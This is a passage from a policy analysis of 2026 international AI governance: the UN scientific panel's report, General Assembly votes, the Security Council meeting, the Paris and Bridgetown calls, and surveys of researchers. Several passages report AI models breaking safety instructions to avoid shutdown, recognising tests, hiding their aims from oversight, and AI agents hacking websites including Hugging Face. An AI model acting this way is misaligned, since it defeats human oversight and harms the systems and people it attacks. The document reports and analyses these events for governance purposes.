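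### The report of July 2026

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. In between, members held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Ressa said at the launch that the members had written the report in about a month and a half, according to a United Nations transcript.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described its report as a "broad consensus" and added that it did not expect any member to endorse every point. Ressa went further at the launch, calling the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and "the minimum we all agree on". The second phrase overstates the agreement, because the panel's rule lets members reject individual findings. Readers cannot tell how many of the 40 members support any particular sentence, including those on loss of control.

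The panel divided its findings into seven domains:

- AI science and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- governance and reliability

The report has no separate domain for catastrophic risk. Its main passage on loss of control is one item in a two-page discussion of AI agents, and the subject comes up again in the security chapter, which also covers electronic waste. Together with a few sentences elsewhere, these passages would fill perhaps two pages of the report, which is nearly 40 pages long without references.

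The panel wrote that the risk of losing control of AI systems "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot reliably detect a model that hides its abilities or aims. In laboratory tests, models have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some also recognise when they are being tested. The panel added that companies' growing use of AI to write their own code makes loss of control more likely.

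Misuse gets more space, nearly all of it on cyberattacks. A two-page box describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found software flaws that people had missed for decades, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Firefox's developers, with help from advanced models, fixed 423 security bugs in the browser in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Attackers could use the same ability to find flaws before anyone repairs them.

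The panel wrote much less about biological weapons and listed them among the subjects on which it could not draw confident conclusions. It cited studies showing that AI is lowering the expertise someone needs to develop and use a biological agent, but called the extent of the risk "poorly understood". The panel was more cautious than the contributors to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, who thought a major AI-enabled attack might be possible within months or years.

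The best-known sentence about the report comes from a United Nations (2026) press release, not the report itself. In it, Bengio said that "science currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Shein presented this as the panel's finding, and Le Poidevin, writing for Reuters, attributed the warning to the panel. The panel wrote more narrowly that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions, and separately that the gap between AI's abilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Bengio's sentence is a reasonable inference from these two statements, but the panel's 40 members did not agree on it as a joint text.

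The panel gave no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. It says its mandate includes documenting scientific disagreement, but its passages on loss of control leave out researchers who think the danger is remote. The International AI Safety Report dealt with this better by setting out the range of expert opinion.

The panel did not always keep to its rule against giving advice. It described a move from policing online content to regulating the design of AI systems as the "most urgent governance shift required". It also called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between governments, scientists and developers, which favours the UN, the panel's own host. These statements come close to recommendations, though neither is about catastrophic risk.

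### Geneva, Barbados and New York

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, alongside the AI for Good summit, a yearly event run by the UN's telecommunications agency. Its co-chairs were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. Over 30 panel members were due to attend. The resolution's programme consists of a plenary with a segment for senior government figures, a presentation of the panel's report and thematic discussions.

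At the report's launch, Ressa told journalists that "the prescribing" would happen in Geneva, and Bengio said that the Dialogue had a mandate to find convergence among states. The Assembly had asked only that governments discuss cooperation and share experience at the first meeting, and that the two co-chairs then write a summary. Governments do not negotiate or adopt such a summary, so any red line mentioned in it would show only that a participant had raised it, not that any state had accepted it. This format was unlikely to produce the outcome document listing red lines that the Global Call's organisers had hoped for.

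Many governments also have priorities other than safety. Bengio recalled that when he and Ressa met the General Assembly in June, member states asked many questions about the gap between countries with and without advanced AI, the concentration of power, and their own sovereignty. Safety advocates can connect their concerns to these priorities, since a country that cannot test a foreign model cannot tell whether the model is dangerous.

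On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a separate summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, with no plan to negotiate rules. In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Gill told Goldberg that the reason was concern over recent incidents in which AI models had hacked into websites and acted against the goals people had given them. He added that 135 countries had mentioned AI in their speeches to the Assembly in September, up from about 50 the year before.

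There, Guterres called for a common framework that would include comparable safety assessments, shared terms, lessons from serious incidents and more capacity for countries to test AI themselves (WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026)). Gill had said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

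Guterres's list closely resembles the gaps the panel identified in July, when it complained of missing evaluation standards and weak testing capacity in most countries. This could be an early sign of the panel's influence. But Gill's office runs the panel's secretariat and Gill also spoke for the summit, so UN officials may have brought the same priorities to both. The incidents were also an obvious reason to ask for shared reporting.

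The second Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027, where the panel is to present its next annual report. The Dialogue's co-chairs will also hold the consultations on "common understandings", which feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. At that review the Assembly can decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. Advocates who want red lines in a UN text can use those consultations to press for them, but they will first have to persuade governments to treat red lines as a priority.

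### Advocates inside the panel

Bengio and Ressa both signed the Global Call, so advocates gained a position inside the UN. As co-chairs, they can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, which gives them regular access to governments. They cannot make rules or require anything of developers.

Advocacy in 2025 deserves little credit for the panel's existence, since governments had promised to create it in 2024. Guterres told the panel's first meeting that an earlier UN advisory body had recommended it. The appointments depended on Guterres and the Assembly, and the records do not show whether anyone campaigned for Bengio or Ressa.

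Bengio's earlier work had some influence on the panel's report. The panel cites the International AI Safety Report for one of its main ideas, the "evidence dilemma": governments need evidence before they act, but it may arrive too late to be useful. It also cites that report when discussing AI whose behaviour departs from human goals. On the five-level scale, this is influence on a text. It is harder to say whether the passages on loss of control would have been weaker without him, because the experiments on deception were already public and other computer scientists on the panel could have included them. The panel gave them little space, which suggests that Bengio did not, or could not, build the report around his greatest worry.

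Some will object that people who have asked governments for red lines should not lead a body that tells governments what the science shows. Such leaders might favour evidence for their cause, perhaps without noticing, and a government that dislikes the cause would have an easy excuse to ignore the evidence. The press release gives this objection some support, since Bengio warned in it of catastrophic harm and Ressa of risks "to our species", both speaking as co-chairs. McNeil (2026) raised a broader doubt in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*. He argued that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is already political, and that the panel's claim to independence needs more support. He complained that the panel was too keen to spread AI, which is nearly the opposite of what a critic of the Global Call would expect.

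The panel's defenders can point out that the co-chairs are two of its 40 members. Each member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. Ressa described her colleagues as physicists, doctors, economists, computer scientists and a philosopher, most of whom had never worked together. Any contested claim had to satisfy them. Bengio told journalists that he and Ressa take part in policy debates outside the panel, as many scientists do, but recommendations from the panel would politicise its work. He cited the political wrangling over the climate panel's summaries as a warning.

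This defence is fairly convincing for the report, whose treatment of catastrophic risk is restrained. It is less convincing for press conferences, where 38 colleagues do not edit the answers. Ressa once told reporters that she was speaking for herself and "not as a panel chair", and making that distinction more often would help. Barring everyone who had signed an appeal would be a poor solution, because it would exclude many of the researchers who know the most about the danger.

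### Two reports on the same science

Like the International AI Safety Report, the UN Panel gives its experts control of the text and gives no policy advice. The table shows where the two differ.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned by | Countries at the Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly |
| Subject | General-purpose AI, mainly its risks | All non-military AI, including its benefits |
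| From political decision to first publication | About six months | About 21 months |
| Where governments discuss it | AI summits | Global Dialogue |

The panel worked quickly once it existed, but governments took 17 months to appoint its members after promising to create it. The Safety Report avoided this delay because a smaller group of willing governments could ask Bengio to start. The UN Panel can also publish quickly between its annual reports. Its September brief on AI agents came out within about two months of the attack on Hugging Face.

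The UN panel and the Safety Report partly duplicate each other on loss of control and misuse, though the Safety Report goes into more depth and the panel borrows from it. They also overlap on bias, disinformation and economic disruption, which *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the Safety Report's interim edition, already covered in 2024. The panel adds a good deal on languages, farming, schools and health care in poorer countries. Governments should not count agreement between the two on loss of control as two independent findings, because Bengio leads both and one cites the other.

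The panel's main advantage is its wide audience. It cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. All of them can vote in the General Assembly and attend the Dialogue, but only some have been invited to the AI summits or asked to nominate an adviser to the Safety Report. The panel may be their first official source on these risks, though few of them have a leading developer to regulate.

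## How governments voted and what they signed

On 24 September 2025, a month after the General Assembly agreed to create the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue, the United States rejected international governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government opposed any attempt by international bodies to put AI under central control, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom (2025). China's deputy foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, replied that China supported a central role for the UN. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that critics had misrepresented the UN's work and that regulation would stay with national governments.

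Trump had sounded friendlier the day before, when he told the General Assembly that his government would lead work on an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive part. But he did not offer to accept limits on AI.

Eighteen months earlier, the United States had sponsored the Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed unanimously. The US ambassador at the time said innovation and regulation complement each other, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report. According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2024), about 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored the US resolution, and in July 2024 140 countries backed a Chinese resolution on wider access to AI for developing countries.

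The Trump administration later opposed the UN's new AI bodies, but in August 2025 it let the resolution creating them pass without a vote. At the same meeting it cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. American diplomats were therefore willing to cast a lone vote that morning, but apparently did not think the AI resolution warranted one. Either their position hardened over the next few months or they had paid little attention to a panel that had no members yet.

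### The vote to appoint the Panel

On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. It held a vote only because the United States requested one. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

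The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, not "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. According to AP, she also said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that it disliked the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the Panel's members.

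The UN could answer the last complaint by publishing more about how it picks candidates. The other complaints are harder to answer, because the Panel only summarises research and cannot regulate anything. Lovelace was presumably objecting to what such a body might lead to. Her objection was specific to AI, since at the same meeting the Assembly appointed an American to the UN's inspection unit without a vote.

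Ukraine abstained, but its delegate supported the Panel and objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, a Russian nominee who the delegate said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The remaining 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote, which is weak evidence of opposition because delegations miss votes for many reasons.

The supporters also wanted different things from the Panel. China asked it to treat help for countries with little AI capacity as a "core issue", and Uruguay, speaking for a large group of developing countries, asked for fair inclusion in AI governance. The European Union stressed scientific independence, and Britain urged the Panel's members to publish their rules for handling evidence and disagreement. The 117 votes show broad support for a common source of facts about AI, but they are little evidence of how many governments would accept limits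 on AI. Voting yes did not commit any government to new spending.

### The Russian draft

Nine months later the Panel's supporters split over a Russian draft on AI governance. The General Assembly's Second Committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which took the figures from a UN press release. Russian officials counted 42 abstentions, but the UN's figure is probably more reliable because its own staff record the votes.

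Russia's UN mission called the draft a resolution in support of the functioning of the Panel and the Global Dialogue and dated the vote to 24 November, the Russian site 72news reported. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the draft has 13 paragraphs and states that governments must respect and protect human rights throughout the life of an AI system. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, adds that the draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies, calls for wider access for developing countries and leaves out military uses. None of these accounts mentions dangerous capabilities or loss of control, so the vote was not a test of support for safety rules.

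Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft. China, India, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Qatar voted for it, according to the Russian site Nakanune. Mexico also voted for it. The opponents included the United States, Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay. Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the European Union also objected.

Most of these opponents had welcomed the Panel in February, and the reasons they gave in November were mainly procedural. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence another UN process before anyone had discussed the substance. Ireland apparently meant the consultations on "common understandings" planned for 2027, which CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* describes. Diplomats like to reuse wording that a UN body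 has already approved, so adopting the resolution before those talks would have made them more likely to use Russia's wording.

Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Britain said the vote showed that the draft lacked consensus, though Britain's own objection was part of the reason for the lack of consensus. Mexico shared some of the concerns about procedure and asked governments to respect the mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue, but voted yes.

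Russia's sponsorship of the draft probably mattered too, though it does not appear in the reported explanations. Western governments have been reluctant to give Russia diplomatic successes since it invaded Ukraine, and the co-sponsors would not have reassured them. Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, gave a different explanation, saying that Western governments were using pretexts to delay decisions, especially on sharing technology. He had an interest in saying so, but many developing countries share this suspicion, which would help explain why the draft won.

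The United States objected to the substance of the Russian draft, which it said favoured particular technologies and approaches. The 57 countries that voted no therefore had different motives. The United States thinks the UN should not have such bodies, while the others thought they were protecting them. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against both the appointment of the Panel's members and the Russian draft.

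The most discouraging part for advocates is that European governments, which are among the most likely supporters of binding safety rules, ended up on the opposite side from developing countries, which supply most of the votes in the Assembly. A resolution on red lines would need support from both groups to carry much weight. It would also need to offer something on access to technology and have a sponsor that both groups trust. Costa Rica and Spain managed this in 2025 with the resolution that created the Panel. Even small practical matters can lose votes. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue.

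The Russian draft may still be a poor guide to how a safety resolution would do. The European explanations don't rule out support for safety rules that a different country proposed through the agreed process. AI texts can also win large majorities. In 2024 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a draft on the risks of military AI by 165 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. But that draft only encouraged governments to discuss the subject and cooperate voluntarily.

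The full Assembly is due to vote on the Russian draft in December, and no vote had been reported by the start of the month. If the draft passes, it will be a recommendation.

### The Security Council hears from the developers

The Security Council discussed AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025. On 23 September 2026 France called another meeting during the General Assembly's busiest week and invited Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face to speak.

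Bengio made the most demanding requests. In his speech, which he published as *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he asked for agreement that nobody should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm. Developers would have to convince independent experts that a system was safe to train, and then that it was safe to release. Governments would license the most advanced systems, as they do medicines and aircraft, and require developers to carry liability insurance. He also wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and research on AI that is safe by design, backed by international agreements.

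News agencies identified Bengio as co-chair of the UN Panel, which is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. He did not tell the Council whether he was speaking for the Panel or for himself. A government that already distrusted the Panel could easily have taken licensing to be the Panel's recommendation.

Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio made a similar demand but wanted a licence and independent experts to judge the evidence, whereas Altman asked governments for common standards to measure capabilities and risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing newly found vulnerabilities.

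Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for ways for states to evaluate advanced models and verify what other countries were doing, and for international reporting of serious safety incidents. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July, spoke about defence. His staff had used a Chinese model against the attack because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. This complicates the case for strict limits on what models will do, since limits meant to stop attackers may also hinder defenders.

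The five permanent members took different positions. French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot urged governments to write rules together within the UN. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not leave it to technology companies to protect the public, Hürriyet Daily News reported. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted stronger regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He also accused unnamed major powers of trying to preserve their lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony", according to the Russian outlet CNews.

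Kratsios again spoke for the United States. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said, and he wanted international bodies to help countries build their own expertise by sharing good practice. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, said that reducing AI's risks depended first on human control, but that each country should decide on the controls for itself. He added that international talks should be between governments and work by consensus.

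Russia and the United States both wanted national governments to set the rules, although they voted on opposite sides two months later. China was closer to France and Britain in appealing for cooperation, but none of the reports describes it offering to let outsiders test Chinese models. The United States would almost certainly have vetoed a Council resolution on licensing, and Russia probably would have too.

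The meeting apparently ended without a resolution or joint statement, since neither the Xinhua nor the Reuters accounts mention one. It gave the advocates and developers attention at the highest level of the UN and a place on the Council's agenda for a day. Guterres raised the subject again at a Council debate on 24 November, where he asked for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to verify their risks. He also said that countries with the greatest AI capabilities carried the greatest responsibility, Xinhua reported.

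### The Paris Call

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is the most specific text on catastrophic risk that governments signed that year. The statement from President Macron's February 2025 summit had not mentioned loss of control. The Paris Call's signatories promised a common framework for assessing models, covering loss of control, cyber-attacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to ABC Color. They agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They also promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

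The wording is weaker on creating new institutions, where governments will only study whether to set up an international mechanism for cooperation on incidents. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the meeting that countries could monitor models differently, which leaves them a good deal of discretion within a "common framework".

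Four of the companies that signed the Paris Call, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, had already accepted similar duties by signing the EU Code, which asks them for outside evaluation and incident reports. For these four, the main additions seem to be the public repository and the promise to reach beyond Europe. The European Union, which can fine them, had no official representative at the meeting.

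The number of signatories grew quickly. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the first six states to sign were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. By 20 November, 17 states and 10 AI developers had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), and a few days later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government. The speed suggests real interest, but also that signing did not require a new law or much money.

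Neither the United States nor China signed the Call. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attended, so the US government heard the arguments before declining. Macron claimed to have secured commitments "from everyone" (NDTV, *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures*, 2026), which is an overstatement if he was including Bessent. No Chinese official was on the French list of participants, so it is unclear whether China refused or was never asked. China had signed Macron's milder statement in 2025. Without the two countries, the Call covers the American developers that chose to sign and none of their Chinese rivals.

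Norway and Finland issued a separate call for control of the most advanced AI models. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed it, nearly twice as many states as had signed the Paris Call by then.

### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held their summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. At its close, Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He wanted national systems that fit together rather than identical rules everywhere, Berliner Zeitung reported. Governments have no obligation to meet the deadline, and Guterres's term ends in December 2026, so his successor will have to keep pressing them.

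The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Despite its name, the text asks governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed that neighbouring countries share computing power. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said they had urged support for an international initiative to keep advanced models under human control.

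The organisers had a practical reason for this mixture, though an advocate might see it as diluting safety. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that rich countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A government without such a team can do little with a warning about a rogue agent. Guterres has proposed a fund for AI capacity with about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the summit's text lists no donors.

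Mottley made the most concrete proposal. She said an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should buy AI systems only on the condition that it can shut them down. A country can put that condition in its own contracts without a treaty or American consent. But Barbados is a small customer, and a developer might give up the sale unless many governments demanded the same terms.

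The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and the organisers expected Chinese experts. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that either government had made a commitment, and it was unclear which states would formally join the Call to Action.

### What the count of speeches can prove

Gill introduced the Bridgetown summit by noting that 135 leaders raised AI in their speeches to the General Assembly in September 2026, up from three in 2017. That is about 70% of the UN's members, so the lack of binding rules is not because governments have failed to notice AI.

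The count of mentions does not show what the leaders wanted. UN News described them as raising "concerns", but not all of them wanted limits on AI. Trump used part of his speech to reject global control of AI, saying he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution", according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. The count would treat him the same as a leader who asked for a ban on self-replicating AI. Other leaders may have talked about schools, jobs or data centres.

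The comparison with 2017 also overstates the advocates' influence. In 2017 ChatGPT was still five years away and few leaders had used a product they would have called AI, so the count would have risen a great deal without any campaign. The increase from about 50 in 2025 is more informative because the technology was already familiar. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months before the 2026 speeches, which gave leaders an obvious reason to mention AI.

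There were 135 speeches, but 32 states signed the Norwegian and Finnish call, 18 leaders signed the Paris Call, and no government accepted a new binding duty through any of these meetings. These totals suggest a large drop from speeches to commitments. A better measure would count only leaders who named a specific danger and asked for a specific limit, then check how their governments voted and what they signed.

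### Legal force and the positions of the two main AI powers

None of the acts below requires a developer to do anything.

| Act | Legal force | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Assembly resolution on AI, March 2024 | Recommendation | Sponsor | Co-sponsor |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Political declaration | Did not sign | Signed |
| Resolution creating the Panel and Dialogue, August 2025 | Creates UN bodies, binds no state | Let it pass without a vote | Let it pass without a vote |
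| Appointment of the Panel, February 2026 | Takes effect within the UN | Against | In favour |
| Security Council meeting, September 2026 | None | Opposed global regulation | Asked for stronger rules and cooperation |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Political promise, no penalties | Attended, did not sign | Did not sign |
| Bridgetown Call to Action, November 2026 | Political appeal | No reported commitment | No reported commitment |
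| Russian draft, November 2026 | Committee approval, a recommendation if the Assembly adopts it | Against | In favour |

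## Surveys and experiments on expert consensus

Surveys of AI researchers can show whether the wider field shares the views of the invited scientists who wrote the consensus documents. Advocates assume that people change their minds once they learn what scientists agree on. Psychologists have tested that assumption in experiments, many of them on climate change.

### What AI researchers agree on

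The longest-running survey comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. The survey had 352 respondents in 2016 and 2,778 in 2023, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Grace's team ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the team invited 19,874 people who had published in 2023 in a leading AI journal or at one of five leading conferences. About 10% replied, and the team analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake.

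Respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high figures.

| Subject | Answers in December 2024 |
|---|---|
| Chance of extinction or permanent loss of power | Lower quartile 1%, median 10%, upper quartile 25% |
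| Safety research | 72% wanted more or much more |
| Best pace of AI development over the next five years | 34% faster, 29% the current pace, 34% slower |
| False information, such as deepfakes | 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern |
| Dangerous groups gaining powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | About 70% saw the same level of concern |
| Very powerful AI with badly set goals | 46% saw the same level of concern |

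AI researchers agree on the need for more safety research, but not on how likely a catastrophe is or how fast development should go. This supports the Singapore Consensus's call for research much better than it supports a general slowdown. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* found that 69% of respondents wanted more safety research, up from 49% in 2016, so the agreement predates the advocacy of 2025. The question about pace does not cover narrower limits, so a researcher could want faster progress and still support a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons.

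In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania concluded from the spread of estimates that the field "can't agree on anything", which leaves outsiders with no consensus to trust. One of his readers replied that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies. That is a good answer to people who oppose any policy, but a government would presumably accept a much more expensive policy to avoid the higher risk. Another reader pointed out that some low estimates may assume that governments will restrict AI. Those estimates would not be arguments against regulation.

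### Reasons to doubt the surveys

The low response rate is a bigger problem than the number of respondents. If only half of the nonrespondents wanted more safety research, the share among everyone invited would be about 52%, not 72% (0.1 × 72 + 0.9 × 50). Grace's team looked for this kind of bias in its 2023 survey and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. This is reassuring, but the team could not compare respondents' opinions with those of nonrespondents.

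Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He complained that it asked many questions from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace replied to her critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimated the method's robustness because of misunderstandings.

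Question wording affects the answers. In the 2024 survey, the median respondent gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When respondents were asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. In another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern, Portfolio reported. The result suggests that few researchers share the advocates' priorities, although a researcher can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about something else.

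Selection could bias the surveys in either direction. People who are optimistic about what AI can achieve may be more likely to become AI researchers, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out. AI Impacts probably also reached too few staff at the leading developers, because they now publish less. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 prominent researchers from developers and universities, too few to show how common their views are. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth.

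Selection has a much larger effect when people choose to attend an event about the danger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience gave an average estimate of 50.5% for extinction before the event began, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers who were asked nearly the same question in 2023. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. An organiser who polled either group would greatly overestimate the level of alarm in the field.

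Advocates sometimes reply that sceptics know too little about AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with basic AI safety concepts were also the least worried. But a one-time survey cannot show whether learning about safety made people worry or worried people chose to learn about it.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, made a more basic objection to such estimates. She said scientific claims must be open to proof or disproof, according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk against past extinctions, whether it is 10% or a confident zero, so the surveys measure opinion and not the risk itself.

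All the large surveys predate the incidents of 2026. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Almost 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems. About 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, yet nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of almost ten percentage points.

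### How the gateway belief model works

The gateway belief model, a theory from research on climate communication, describes how learning about a scientific consensus could change people's minds. Many people underestimate how far climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. According to the model, correcting this "gateway" belief makes people somewhat more likely to believe in human-caused climate change and to worry about it, which in turn makes them more likely to support public action.

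The experiments measure effects in standard deviations, written *d* or *g*, which compare the difference between groups with the ordinary variation between people. With an effect of 0.5, the average person who saw the message scores higher than about 69% of those who did not. With an effect of 0.1, the figure is about 54%, and with no effect it would be 50%.

Across 43 experiments on climate change, vaccination and genetically modified food, a single message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 but their own belief in the scientific facts by only 0.12.

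*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), a later study of 10,527 people, reported that telling people about the consensus reduced their misperceptions of it by 0.47 but increased belief in climate change only slightly. The message had no direct effect on support for public action. Adding that scientists also agree climate change is a crisis worked no better. Both messages worked best on people with larger misperceptions, including those who distrusted climate scientists and those on the political right. The participants came from online convenience samples, so they may not represent their countries.

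*A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) is more favourable. It pooled nine studies with 12,975 participants and found that consensus messages increased support for public action through the model's intermediate steps.

The two findings are compatible, because a message's effect shrinks at each step from perceived agreement to worry to support for action. As an invented example, suppose a message raises perceived agreement by 0.5, each unit of perceived agreement raises worry by 0.3, and each unit of worry raises support for action by 0.4. The message would then raise support by 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.06. A researcher would need about 4,400 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. The 27-country test divided its participants among different messages and could easily have missed it.

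The later steps in the model also rest on weaker evidence than the first. Researchers randomly assign who sees the message, so they can be confident that it changes perceived agreement. Worry, however, is not randomly assigned. People who worry more may support action for some other reason, such as their politics, and this could appear in the statistical model as an effect of worry.

### Doubts about consensus messages

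Many experimenters ask people to estimate the consensus, show them the true figure and then ask again. This may prompt people to correct themselves in a way that a newspaper article would not. Researchers who left out the first question found no significant total effect on people's views about climate change.

Dan Kahan, who studies how group loyalties affect people's beliefs about science, questions whether laboratory results carry over to real debates, where people hear competing messages and often interpret them to fit what their own side thinks. Some people also resist messages that seem to tell them what to believe, a response psychologists call reactance. Rode (2022) noted that one study had linked reactance to lower policy support, but that the total effect of consensus messages on policy support was still unknown.

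AI also lacks the level of agreement behind the usual climate message, which states that 97% of scientists agree. An honest message about AI could state that 72% of surveyed researchers want more safety research, but it could not claim similar agreement about catastrophe. Pooled results from 43 articles on scientific uncertainty suggest that telling people experts disagree makes their attitudes slightly less favourable (*d* = −0.12), without changing how credible they find the message. The International AI Safety Report may therefore be slightly less persuasive because it sets out experts' disagreements, but it probably doesn't lose much trust.

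Consensus messages may work better on subjects that people do not yet associate with a political party. This is still partly true of AI, so a good message about AI could have a larger effect than the climate results suggest.

### Messages about AI risk

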